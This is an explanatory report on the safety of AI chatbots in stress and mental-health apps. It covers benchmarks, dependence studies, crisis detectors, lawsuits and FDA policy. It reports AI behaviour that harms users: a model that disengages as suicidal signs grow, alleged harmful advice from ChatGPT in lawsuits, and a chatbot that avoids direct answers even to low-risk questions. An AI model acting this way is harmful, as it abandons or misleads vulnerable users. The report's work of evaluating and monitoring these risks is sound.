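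Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. When the researchers rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, the next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average. An app that checked each reply before sending it might therefore also prevent some later problems.

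The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so these scores are not error rates for everyday use. The models scored significantly better with psychologically healthy simulated users. They also did best when vulnerable users wanted reassurance or quick relief, which is close to what people want from a stress app. But a soothing reply that encourages avoidance may cause harm over weeks, which a ten-turn conversation can't show.

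Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the automated scores against 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. The scores correlated at 0.49 with the clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same exchange. The automated judge was therefore about as dependable as a single clinician, but clinicians often disagree about which replies are concerning.

The judge and the simulated user were both versions of Claude, which might have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. They still rank it first, but they compare this score with GPT-5's 3.02 from the original test. They would have to rescore the other models as well to find out how far the ranking depends on the judge.

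Clinicians rated 44% of the simulated conversations as reading like genuine exchanges, another 36% as broadly plausible, and only 1% as clearly artificial. This is good evidence that the messages looked human, but weaker evidence that real users would behave the same way. Real users change the subject, leave out important facts or close the app after two messages.

Newer tests are designed to capture some of this. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, clinicians wrote the scenarios and varied how much the teenager disclosed or whether the teenager accepted an offer of help. Clinicians also judged whether the simulated teenagers' messages sounded realistic, without knowing which program had written them. In a similar test for stress apps, the simulated user could mention only tiredness at first and reveal months of breathlessness only if the chatbot asked.

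Good test results can also fail to carry over to real users. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that language models excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge, yet people who used them for medical decisions did no better than those who used traditional methods. Part of the skill is asking for the right information, which the tests don't measure because their questions already contain it.

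None of these tests covers a purpose-built stress app. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested general-purpose models without the extra instructions and filters that companies may add to their products. A stress app based on one of these models could be safer because its maker added good filters, or less safe because its maker instructed it to be endlessly supportive. Buyers have little public evidence of which is the case. Companies could provide more by running such tests on their finished apps and publishing the failures.

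### What real users do with the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) studied real conversations between GPT-4o and a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most discussed their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted about hobbies.

Potentially harmful advice was rare. An automated filter, trained on ratings by clinicians and other professionals, checked every reply before participants saw it. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one of these. At that rate, a million such conversations without a filter would include almost 10,000 with potentially harmful advice.

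The true rate may be higher, because the researchers read only flagged replies and would have missed any harmful ones that the filter let through. The filter also had no access to facts that users left out, so it could catch advice to stop taking a medicine but not a relaxation exercise suggested to someone with undiagnosed anaemia. Instructing the model to follow safe practice did not detectably change how often it gave harmful advice, which supports filtering replies as well.

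Two to three weeks after the conversation, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems. But the group that discussed problems had no better well-being than the group that talked about hobbies. The study tested only one conversation with a 2024 model, and the comparison group also talked to a chatbot, so repeated use or a structured stress exercise might do more. Still, the result shows that people's willingness to follow a chatbot's advice is not evidence that it helps them.

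### Dependence

A person who used to phone a friend after a bad day may start opening an app instead. This is useful if the app helps on evenings when the friend is busy, but it may do the person more harm than good if they stop calling the friend altogether.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants got a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

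People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the four weeks, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This does not show that longer use caused these outcomes, because the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. Heavy use may increase loneliness, but people whose social lives were getting worse during the study may also have turned to the chatbot more.

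On average, loneliness fell slightly over the study, and so did socialising. Since everyone had a chatbot, either change could have been due to the season or holidays. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study is therefore better evidence of who might be at risk than of the effects of prolonged use.

In the randomised comparisons, personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but slightly less dependence, with regression coefficients of 0.03 and −0.06. These results give little reason to fear that talking about one's problems for a few minutes a day creates dependence by itself. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the type of conversation had itself affected, and this may have biased the comparisons.

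*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, twice, about a year apart. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrects for dropout, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the people who left. The study was also observational, and people who seek a companion on Character.AI want something different from people who want help with exam stress.

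An app can also be designed to bring people together. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of the Flourish app in which students' loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but significantly faster among those with the app. The researchers suspect this was because Flourish encouraged students to do things offline, such as thanking someone. A chatbot's effect on loneliness probably depends a good deal on whether it encourages users to connect with other people or keeps them talking to the chatbot.

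Users can become dependent on an app even if it has no chatbot. In *USleep*, a trial of audio programmes for working adults with poor sleep, one reported problem was relying on the app to fall asleep when it wasn't necessary. A stress app could reduce this risk by teaching a breathing exercise until the user can do it without the phone.

### Why "no harm found" can mean little

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers have to look for such events in drug trials, but often don't report them in trials of apps. The table below shows figures from *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* and *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, in that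 order.

| Studies | What researchers reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 23 trials of digital treatments for mental disorders | Adverse events in the main results paper | 6 (26%) |
| 77 studies of mood monitoring in depression and bipolar disorder | Any adverse events | 15 (19%) |
| The same 77 studies | Adverse events measured with a validated questionnaire | 3 (4%) |
| 19 trials of online programmes for young people | How many participants got worse | 3 (16%) |

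Most of these participants had a disorder or clear symptoms, so researchers had more reason to look for harm than in a trial of everyday stress. Trials of stress apps may well be no better at looking for it.

Dropout can hide harm even when researchers look for it, because people upset by an exercise are unlikely to stay for the final questionnaire. In one of the trials with young people, 3% of those who completed the programme had become markedly more depressed, compared with 8% in the control group. In the worst case, if everyone who dropped out of the programme had also got worse, the programme's figure would rise to 12%.

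Small trials can also miss rare harms by chance. Suppose an app seriously upsets 3% of its users. In a trial with 100 users, the chance that nobody is affected is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a trial of that size finds no adverse events, it therefore rules out a rate of harm much above 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. In an app with a million users, 1% would be 10,000 people.

Researchers who ask about harm often find some. In the review *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults*, 18 studies reported on adverse events. Half found none, and in the others 2% to 11% of participants had one. In the USleep trial, 12 people (3.6% of those who downloaded the app) reported negative effects, and some said the process had made them more stressed.

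The USleep researchers also counted the people whose sleep had clearly got worse. There was one in the control group (1%) and five in one of the app groups (almost 5%). These numbers are too small to show that the app caused the difference, but other researchers can combine them with results from other trials.

An average improvement, such as the one in the Mindsurf trial, can also hide users who got worse. Researchers testing a stress app could check for this by asking both groups the same questions about harm, following up people who quit, and reporting how many participants' stress rose by more than measurement error could explain. For a generative chatbot, they should also read a sample of conversations, since users may not realise that a reply was wrong.

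### The advisory and the shortage of care

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association published a health advisory on generative chatbots and wellness apps. It advised people not to rely on them for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, and called for protection against unhealthy dependence and special safeguards for young people. GAO reports similar warnings from experts, who say marketing can lead users to believe that a purpose-built chatbot offers care comparable to a professional's. They also consider it too early to replace professional care with any chatbot.

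Defenders of chatbots reply that many people have no professional to turn to. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, or one for every 7,700. If only a tenth of the population wanted one hour of help a month, each worker would have to provide about 770 hours a month, nearly five times a full-time job. Defenders therefore consider it unfair to compare a chatbot with a good therapist when the alternative is often no help.

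The shortage is a strong reason to offer people something they can use by themselves, but a weaker reason to offer them generative AI. A person with everyday stress can often use a breathing recording, written exercises or a scripted app, or talk to a friend. Trials have not shown that a generated conversation reduces stress more than the same exercises in a plain menu. A company that cites the shortage to justify its chatbot should therefore show that the chatbot works better than these simpler options or reaches people who would not use them.

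The advisory and the reply also concern partly different people. Someone having a stressful month at work may not need the treatment that an app could delay. The danger is greater for someone with a disorder who feels just well enough after each conversation to put off seeing a doctor. Using an app does not always delay treatment, as women with access to Mindsurf became more likely to see a therapist. But users may not recognise that they need more help, so an app should tell them when their stress has lasted too long for self-help and where to go next.

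## Recognising a crisis and bringing in a person

A stress app that lets people type freely needs a way to detect danger and direct the user to a person who can help. A user may open the app because of a deadline and write a few messages later that they no longer want to live. Another may start using it in an ordinary busy month and be seriously ill months later. A notice that the app is only for everyday stress will not keep such people away, and advice to see a doctor about long-lasting stress is little use to someone in immediate danger.

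### How often it happens

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. It warned that these estimates could change materially as its methods improve and its users change.

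Such figures depend heavily on definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* classified 620,699 conversations and found that 0.21% were about mental health under a narrow definition, which required an explicit request for help, and 4.90% under a broad one. A company that counts only explicit statements of risk will likewise report a much lower rate than one that also counts hints.

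Risk is more common in an app for mental health support than in ChatGPT. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. Ash's detector and a later review by clinicians found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in up to 536 of them, or 2.7%. The rate in a stress app probably lies somewhere between ChatGPT's and Ash's, though ChatGPT's is a share of weekly users and Ash's is a share of conversations.

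### From a message to a person

The simplest detector is a list of keywords. It catches explicit statements about suicide, but it also flags "this spreadsheet makes me want to die" and misses someone who writes only that their family would manage better without them. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* reports on a filter that searched about 102,000 chat messages from patients for crisis terms in October 2022. The filter flagged 9,795 messages, but only 529 of them (about 5%) were real crises. It missed another 28, so it caught 95% of the crises.

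A classifier can use the whole sentence and earlier messages to estimate risk, and the app reacts when the estimate passes a threshold. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sword Health that adds two steps. When the classifier flags a message, a second model checks whether the danger is real and current or the user is exaggerating or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot instructions for its next reply, based on clinical guidelines.

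The researchers tested this system on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. It recognised 92% of the conversations that involved risk, but often late. In 55% of these risk conversations, its first alert came at the same message where the psychologists first saw a risk. The alert came earlier in 2%, one message late in 14% and at least two messages late in 21%, and it never came in the remaining 8%. Some of this delay reflects ambiguity about when a risk begins. When more than one psychologist saw a risk, they placed its start at the same message in only 61% of conversations.

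After an alert, the app should stop the stress exercise, since someone who has just mentioned suicide doesn't need more questions about everyday stress. It can show a crisis line, ask a follow-up question such as whether the user is safe right now, or do both. A follow-up question can clear up a false alarm, but a frightened user may answer that everything is fine.

A crisis line helps only if the user can reach it. The US number, 988, is useless to someone in Mexico, and the phone's language setting doesn't reliably show which country the user is in. The app could ask for the country during setup and confirm it in an emergency, in case the user is travelling. The company also has to test the numbers regularly and know when each line is open.

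Many people will not call a stranger, so some products try to involve someone else. In September 2025, OpenAI planned to let ChatGPT users add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Other companies have staff who review alerts. If nobody is on duty at night, an alert may wait until the next working day, and a user who believes someone is watching may not look for help elsewhere. An app without round-the-clock staff should tell users so before they need help.

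### Fifty missed cases and 20,000 false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations involve risk, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. It catches 950 of the risky conversations and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980 conversations. Because risk is so rare, only 950 of its 20,930 alerts (4.5%) are correct. Most stress alerts are wrong for the same reason when most hours are calm.

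Lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity to 99% and reduce specificity to 90%. The detector would then miss only 10 people but raise 99,900 false alarms, about 2,000 more for each additional person it catches.

Published detectors have the same problem. In *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, 98% of the alerts from a health chatbot's crisis detector were correct. But 104 of the 178 test messages were crises, a far higher share than any app would receive. The table applies the error rates of three real detectors to the same million cases.

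| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 98% | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Keyword filter for patients' messages | 95% | 91% | 50 | About 91,000 | 1.0% |
| Health chatbot's detector | 83% | 97% | 170 | About 30,000 | 2.7% |
| Sword Health's system | 92% | 85% | 80 | About 150,000 | 0.6% |

These rows cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the first two real detectors judged single messages, the third judged whole conversations, and their test material differed in difficulty. Sword Health's safe conversations were based on posts about mental health, which are easier to mistake for a crisis than a chat about exam timetables, so its system might raise fewer false alarms in a stress app.

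A second check can remove most false alarms. If it confirms 98% of the 950 correct alerts in the invented example and rejects 95% of the false ones, 931 correct alerts and 999 false ones remain, so nearly half are right. But it also wrongly rejects 19 correct alerts, which raises the total number of missed cases to 69.

The second check matters most if people review the alerts. At five minutes each, the original 20,930 alerts would take about 1,740 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The 1,930 that remain after the second check would take about 160 hours, or four weeks.

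### What each error costs

If the detector misses a suicidal user, the app may respond with a breathing exercise. In the worst case the user dies, and even in a less serious one they may conclude that what they wrote was unimportant.

A false alarm is much less serious than a missed crisis, but it still does harm. A user who writes "my boss is going to kill me" and gets a crisis script will probably find the app stupid. Someone who mentions a suicidal period ten years ago may feel punished for being open, particularly if the script ends the conversation. Both may learn to leave such things out, and then the detector will have no signs to pick up when they are in real danger. This effect is plausible, and a company could easily overlook it because users who hide their distress look the same in its data as users who have none.

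Chatbots can also stop engaging with users who are at risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicidal thoughts. This is the opposite of good clinical practice. A crisis line should add a person to the conversation, but a chatbot that gives the number and then refuses to continue leaves users alone if they don't call.

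The best threshold therefore depends on what an alert triggers, and an app that responds to every alert in the same way will either miss too many people in crisis or interrupt too many others. A small banner with a local crisis number barely disturbs a user who doesn't need it, so an app can show it at a low threshold. Stopping the exercise to ask a question calls for somewhat stronger evidence. Contacting a relative or the emergency services without the user's agreement can frighten people and expose private matters, so it should require strong evidence and, wherever possible, human judgement.

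### How 2026 models respond

Developers' own tests show clear progress. In OpenAI's test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of responses from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in such tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score near 100% would partly depend on whose judgement the company used.

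*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison. It tested 33 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with different instructions and reasoning settings, for a total of 125 combinations. Each combination had 200 conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated users. Most of these users faced one or more of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse), and some faced none. The risk could emerge gradually or through hints.

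The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means drawing out the information needed to understand the danger. Exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, at 98.96, while Claude Fable 5 did best on judgement and exploration combined, at 96.11. A weaker model therefore typically fails by giving a warm, sensible reply that doesn't ask the necessary next question.

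In a stress app, the first sign of danger is often ambiguous. If a user writes "I can't do this any more", the model has to find out whether "this" means their job or their life. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also found that the models they tested handled indirect signals poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often misjudged the user's context.

Using K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues found that therapeutic instructions mainly helped weaker models, and that more reasoning before each reply brought no improvement on average. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model because, it says, such models apply its safety rules more consistently. The finding about reasoning is a reason for caution about this safeguard, but it does not contradict OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI compared different models and K-Bench compared settings of the same model.

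An automated judge scored the K-Bench conversations and matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, so the scoring is fairly dependable. The simulated users are less well validated. Vowels and colleagues compared simulated and real users' messages only in conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore does not show that simulated users express suicidal thoughts as real ones do.

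Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with three GPT-5 models on 30 questions about suicide. On questions that clinicians had rated as high risk, Ash never gave a direct answer, while GPT-5 did so 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, so the newer GPT versions were not safer on this measure. However, a low rate of direct answers can reflect either good judgement or a habit of avoiding the subject. Ash answered directly only 5% of the time even when clinicians had rated the risk as very low. Some of the medium-risk questions were requests for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer may be exactly what that person needs.

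### Several layers of protection

A company can miss fewer cases by using safeguards that fail in different ways. Ash combines a chatbot trained to recognise risk and give crisis resources with a separate detector that checks the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies. When the detector confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot more closely for up to five turns. The user can continue the conversation, so a false alarm is less disruptive.

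MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports that an LLM judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations in the audit, 456 of which Ash's detector had already caught. Clinicians examined the rest and found 80 that involved risk. The chatbot had responded appropriately in 77 of these, so the detector and the chatbot had both failed in three, all of which concerned self-harm, not suicide.

If all 456 of the detector's alerts were right, the detector alone missed 80 of 536 cases (15%) and the two layers together missed three (0.6%), so the second layer was worth having. Stamatis and colleagues report a lower failure rate of 0.38% because they divide the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations, including those that clinicians considered harmless.

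The researchers describe this rate as a lower bound because clinicians did not review conversations that the judge had passed as safe. Four of the six work for Slingshot AI. The audit also counted a case as a success if the user received crisis resources, even if they came too late or the user did not act on them.

Mindsurf, the app in the large Mexican trial, adds people to the automated layers. Angelucci and colleagues describe these safeguards:

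- The AI agent discusses only a limited range of topics. When someone asked for a recipe, for example, it declined and briefly explained the principles of healthy eating.
- The agent watches for signs that users may harm themselves or others. If it detects a risk of self-harm, it acknowledges the distress and, depending on the severity, suggests an emergency number, a helpline or the emergency contact that the user named at registration.
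- A separate AI system looks for signs of acute distress and passes them on for review and, where appropriate, follow-up.
- Mental health professionals read a sample of conversations with identifying details removed. Reviewers check flagged messages for false alarms and other conversations for missed cases.
- The developers regularly test the agent with harmful or unusual messages and use the errors they find to improve detection.

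Reading unflagged conversations is especially valuable because a company that reviews only its alerts cannot find the cases its detector misses. But a small sample will rarely contain one. If a detector misses 50 cases in a million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 conversations at random, on average, to find one missed case. They can find more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold, but they still need to read some at random.

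The topic limits keep the agent away from subjects it handles badly, but they do little to help it recognise a crisis, since a suicidal user is talking about mental health, which is on topic. The emergency contact is a sensible addition for people who would call someone they know but not a helpline. However, the contact may be someone the user is afraid of, so the app should let users change it and offer other options.

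Angelucci and colleagues describe the safeguards but give no error rates or response times. Their trial also doesn't show how well the crisis system works, because even a trial of that size would include few emergencies. Some laws now require chatbots to have a crisis protocol, but a company can have all of these safeguards on paper and still respond too late. According to GAO, experts warn that some guardrails may be ineffective and may not keep up with the technology.

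### Lawsuits over deaths

The best-known lawsuits over deaths concern general-purpose or companion chatbots, but they also matter to makers of stress apps, because these apps may use the same models and attract some of the same users. The accounts below of what the chatbots did are plaintiffs' allegations.

The largest group of lawsuits is in San Francisco Superior Court, where Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

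A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs need to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and that these rules therefore don't apply. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are product defects.

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three lawsuits, including one for the family of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew the boy into dark philosophical conversations and, when he expressed suicidal thoughts, neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) describes a separate lawsuit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide.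 Digital Health Insights reports that Character.AI has also faced lawsuits after a teenager's suicide that relatives link to chatbot conversations.

Other lawsuits allege different failures. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents claim ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce her seizure medicine. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

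*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of a range of illegal conduct. Many of their claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta, which settled in August.

The Lebanese father's complaint that ChatGPT did not end the conversation seems to conflict with the clinical advice to keep talking to someone at risk. An app can address both if it stops the ordinary conversation, talks only about the user's safety and keeps trying to bring in a person. Alerting emergency services is harder, because the company may not know where the user is. With a detector like the one in the invented example, more than nine in ten alerts would also send help to someone who was not in danger. A trained person would have to check each alert first,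 and few stress apps could do that within minutes at any hour.

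## When a stress app counts as a medical device

Most stress apps reach users without any official check of whether they work or can handle an emergency. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The same program can be a medical device or an ordinary consumer product, depending on what its maker says it is for, and most makers of stress apps promise relaxation rather than treatment.

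### Intended use, step by step

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software from this definition if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy revised on 6 January, explains how the agency applies these rules. The policy is not binding, but it shows companies when the FDA will not intervene.

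The FDA expects instructions, promotional materials and the claims users see in the app to match the stated intended use. A disclaimer in small print is therefore unlikely to protect an app whose advertisements promise to cure panic attacks. The policy comes down to three questions:

1. Does the maker claim only to support general health, without mentioning a disease? Relaxation and stress management qualify. If so, skip to question 3.
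2. If the maker mentions a disease, is it well accepted that healthy habits can reduce its risk or impact? And does the maker say only that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it? Unless both answers are yes, the policy does not apply.
3. Is the product low risk? It is not if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls, such as a laser.

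Suppose a company sells an app with breathing exercises, a sleep diary and some CBT lessons, and is choosing between three claims.

| Claim | How it fares in the test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you relax" | General health, no disease, low risk | Not a medical device |
| "Helps people with an anxiety disorder live well" | Mentions a disorder, so the exact wording matters | Doubtful as worded, probably acceptable if reworded |
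| "Treats anxiety disorder" | Promises treatment | Medical device |

A claim that an app helps people relax is easy to classify. The FDA gives software that plays music to relax people and help them manage stress as an example of software that is not a medical device.

The claim about living well is close to one the FDA accepts for software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The company's version leaves out "may", names a disorder and doesn't mention a healthy habit. The company could instead say that the app coaches breathing and relaxation, which may help people live well with anxiety. The FDA accepts a similar claim for migraine. The CBT lessons are harder to describe this way, because CBT is a treatment for anxiety disorders and not just a healthy habit like getting enough sleep.

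Even the reworded claim has a weaker legal basis than the relaxation claim, because Congress excluded only software that is unrelated to disease. The app may technically be a device, but one for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA can change that policy without a new law.

The FDA lists "helps treat an anxiety disorder" among the claims its policy does not cover, so a company that makes this treatment claim would have to follow the rules for devices. For existing therapy software without AI, these rules include software validation, a hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

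The code and its effects on users are the same in all three cases. The FDA cautions that a product covered by the wellness policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

### Stress scores from watches and rings

The 2026 revision of the FDA's general wellness guidance gave makers of wearables more freedom. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the guidance now expressly covers non-invasive products that estimate measures such as blood pressure and heart rate variability. These products may show trends and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery, but they may not diagnose or treat a disease, replace an authorised device or guide medical decisions. Any values that mimic clinical ones need validation.

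That last condition requires watch makers to validate blood pressure readings, because doctors use the same numbers. A stress score from 0 to 100 has no clinical counterpart, so apparently no one has to validate it. A company that makes no medical claims can apparently sell such a score as wellness information, even if the score hardly reflects how stressed users feel.

The policy also lets an app suggest that a user see a professional, as long as its wellness notifications don't name a disease, call a reading abnormal, or provide continuing alerts to manage a condition. An app could say, "Your readings have been outside your usual range this month, and a check-up may be helpful," but not, "Your readings are abnormal and suggest an anxiety disorder." Makers of stress apps therefore can't cite device law as a reason for not telling users when to look for help.

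One confusing passage excludes products whose advertising or interface refers to specific diseases, which would rule out the FDA's own example about living well with anxiety. The passage follows the rules on body measurements, so it probably applies only to products that report such measurements. In that case, a sleep diary could mention anxiety, but perhaps not if it were connected to a watch. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also warns that the revision introduces ambiguities that may be hard to deal with in practice.

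### Chatbots under the wellness policy

The wellness policy does not mention AI or chatbots. A scripted chatbot that guides people through relaxation easily fits the policy, because the maker can check every sentence for medical claims. A generative chatbot might tell a user who has felt anxious for months that they probably have generalised anxiety disorder and propose a treatment plan, even though the company never claimed that the app could do this. The policy does not settle whether such replies make the app a medical device, but if the company knows about them and does nothing, the FDA could reasonably treat them as evidence of the app's intended use.

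People can also use an app for a purpose its maker never advertised, such as relying on a relaxation chatbot to cope with depression. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) at the research institute Data & Society argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the traditional idea of intended use.

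The question about risk does not help much, because the FDA's examples involve physical dangers such as burns and infections, although one could argue that a chatbot needs specific controls since it may not recognize that a user is suicidal. Congress's exclusion for wellness software, as the FDA quotes it, has no risk condition. A chatbot whose only purpose is relaxation is therefore probably outside device law, even if some of its replies are dangerous.

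### The advisory committee of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The chair said the meeting would cover only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, not widely available AI tools. The committee's advice therefore does not apply to ordinary stress apps, but it indicates what experts would want to see from an app that was covered.

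The FDA presented an imaginary LLM-based therapy that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could shorten waiting times and reach more people, but worried about unsafe advice, missed signs of danger and dependence. They recommended:

- **Trials** that use better comparison groups than a waitlist, exclude as few people as possible, and measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. Researchers should also count how often the device misses a safety problem, and should begin with clinicians overseeing its use.
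- **Monitoring** after release for worsening performance, excessive use and gradual expansion into new uses, with a clear way for patients and clinicians to report harm.
- **Labelling** that tells users they are talking to AI, what it is for, what it costs, what happens to their data and what happens in an emergency.

The Mindsurf trial would not meet the recommendation on comparison groups because its control group had no app. The addition of generated answers to Tessa shows why the committee worried about expansion into new uses.

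The FDA also asked the committee about selling such a therapy without a prescription. The committee would consider this only for people with mild depression who already had a diagnosis, and only if the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. It thought a product that diagnosed users would be much riskier, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts. For people aged 21 or under, it wanted large trials and continuous oversight by clinicians.

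A stress app does not claim to diagnose anyone, but its users also start without an assessment, and some have an undiagnosed disorder. The committee called for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness. Without them, a company can avoid all these requirements by describing its app differently.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting entirely by itself, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that explains a breathing exercise would be low on both scales, while software that tells a patient to stop taking a medicine would be much higher because it directs an action that could cause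 serious harm.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software that patients use directly may need stronger controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise errors. The same concern applies to stress apps, whose users may not notice a false claim about a herbal remedy.

Under the proposal, a company would first test its finished product on benchmarks (standard sets of test cases). It would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the software on past patients' messages, letting it work in the background without affecting care, or carrying out a clinical study. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA does not suggest that every device would need a prospective trial.

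The consumer group Public Citizen wants more than this and has called for at least two randomised trials of any therapy chatbot (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026). Benchmarks can reveal dangerous replies but not whether people feel better. A company that wants to claim a benefit should therefore have to run a trial, even if benchmarks provide most of the evidence on safety.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would be particularly difficult for a stress app, because many people stop using it within weeks and the company may never learn how they fared.

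Many products also rely on another company's language model, which may change without the product maker's involvement. The FDA would hold the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models for use in reviews.

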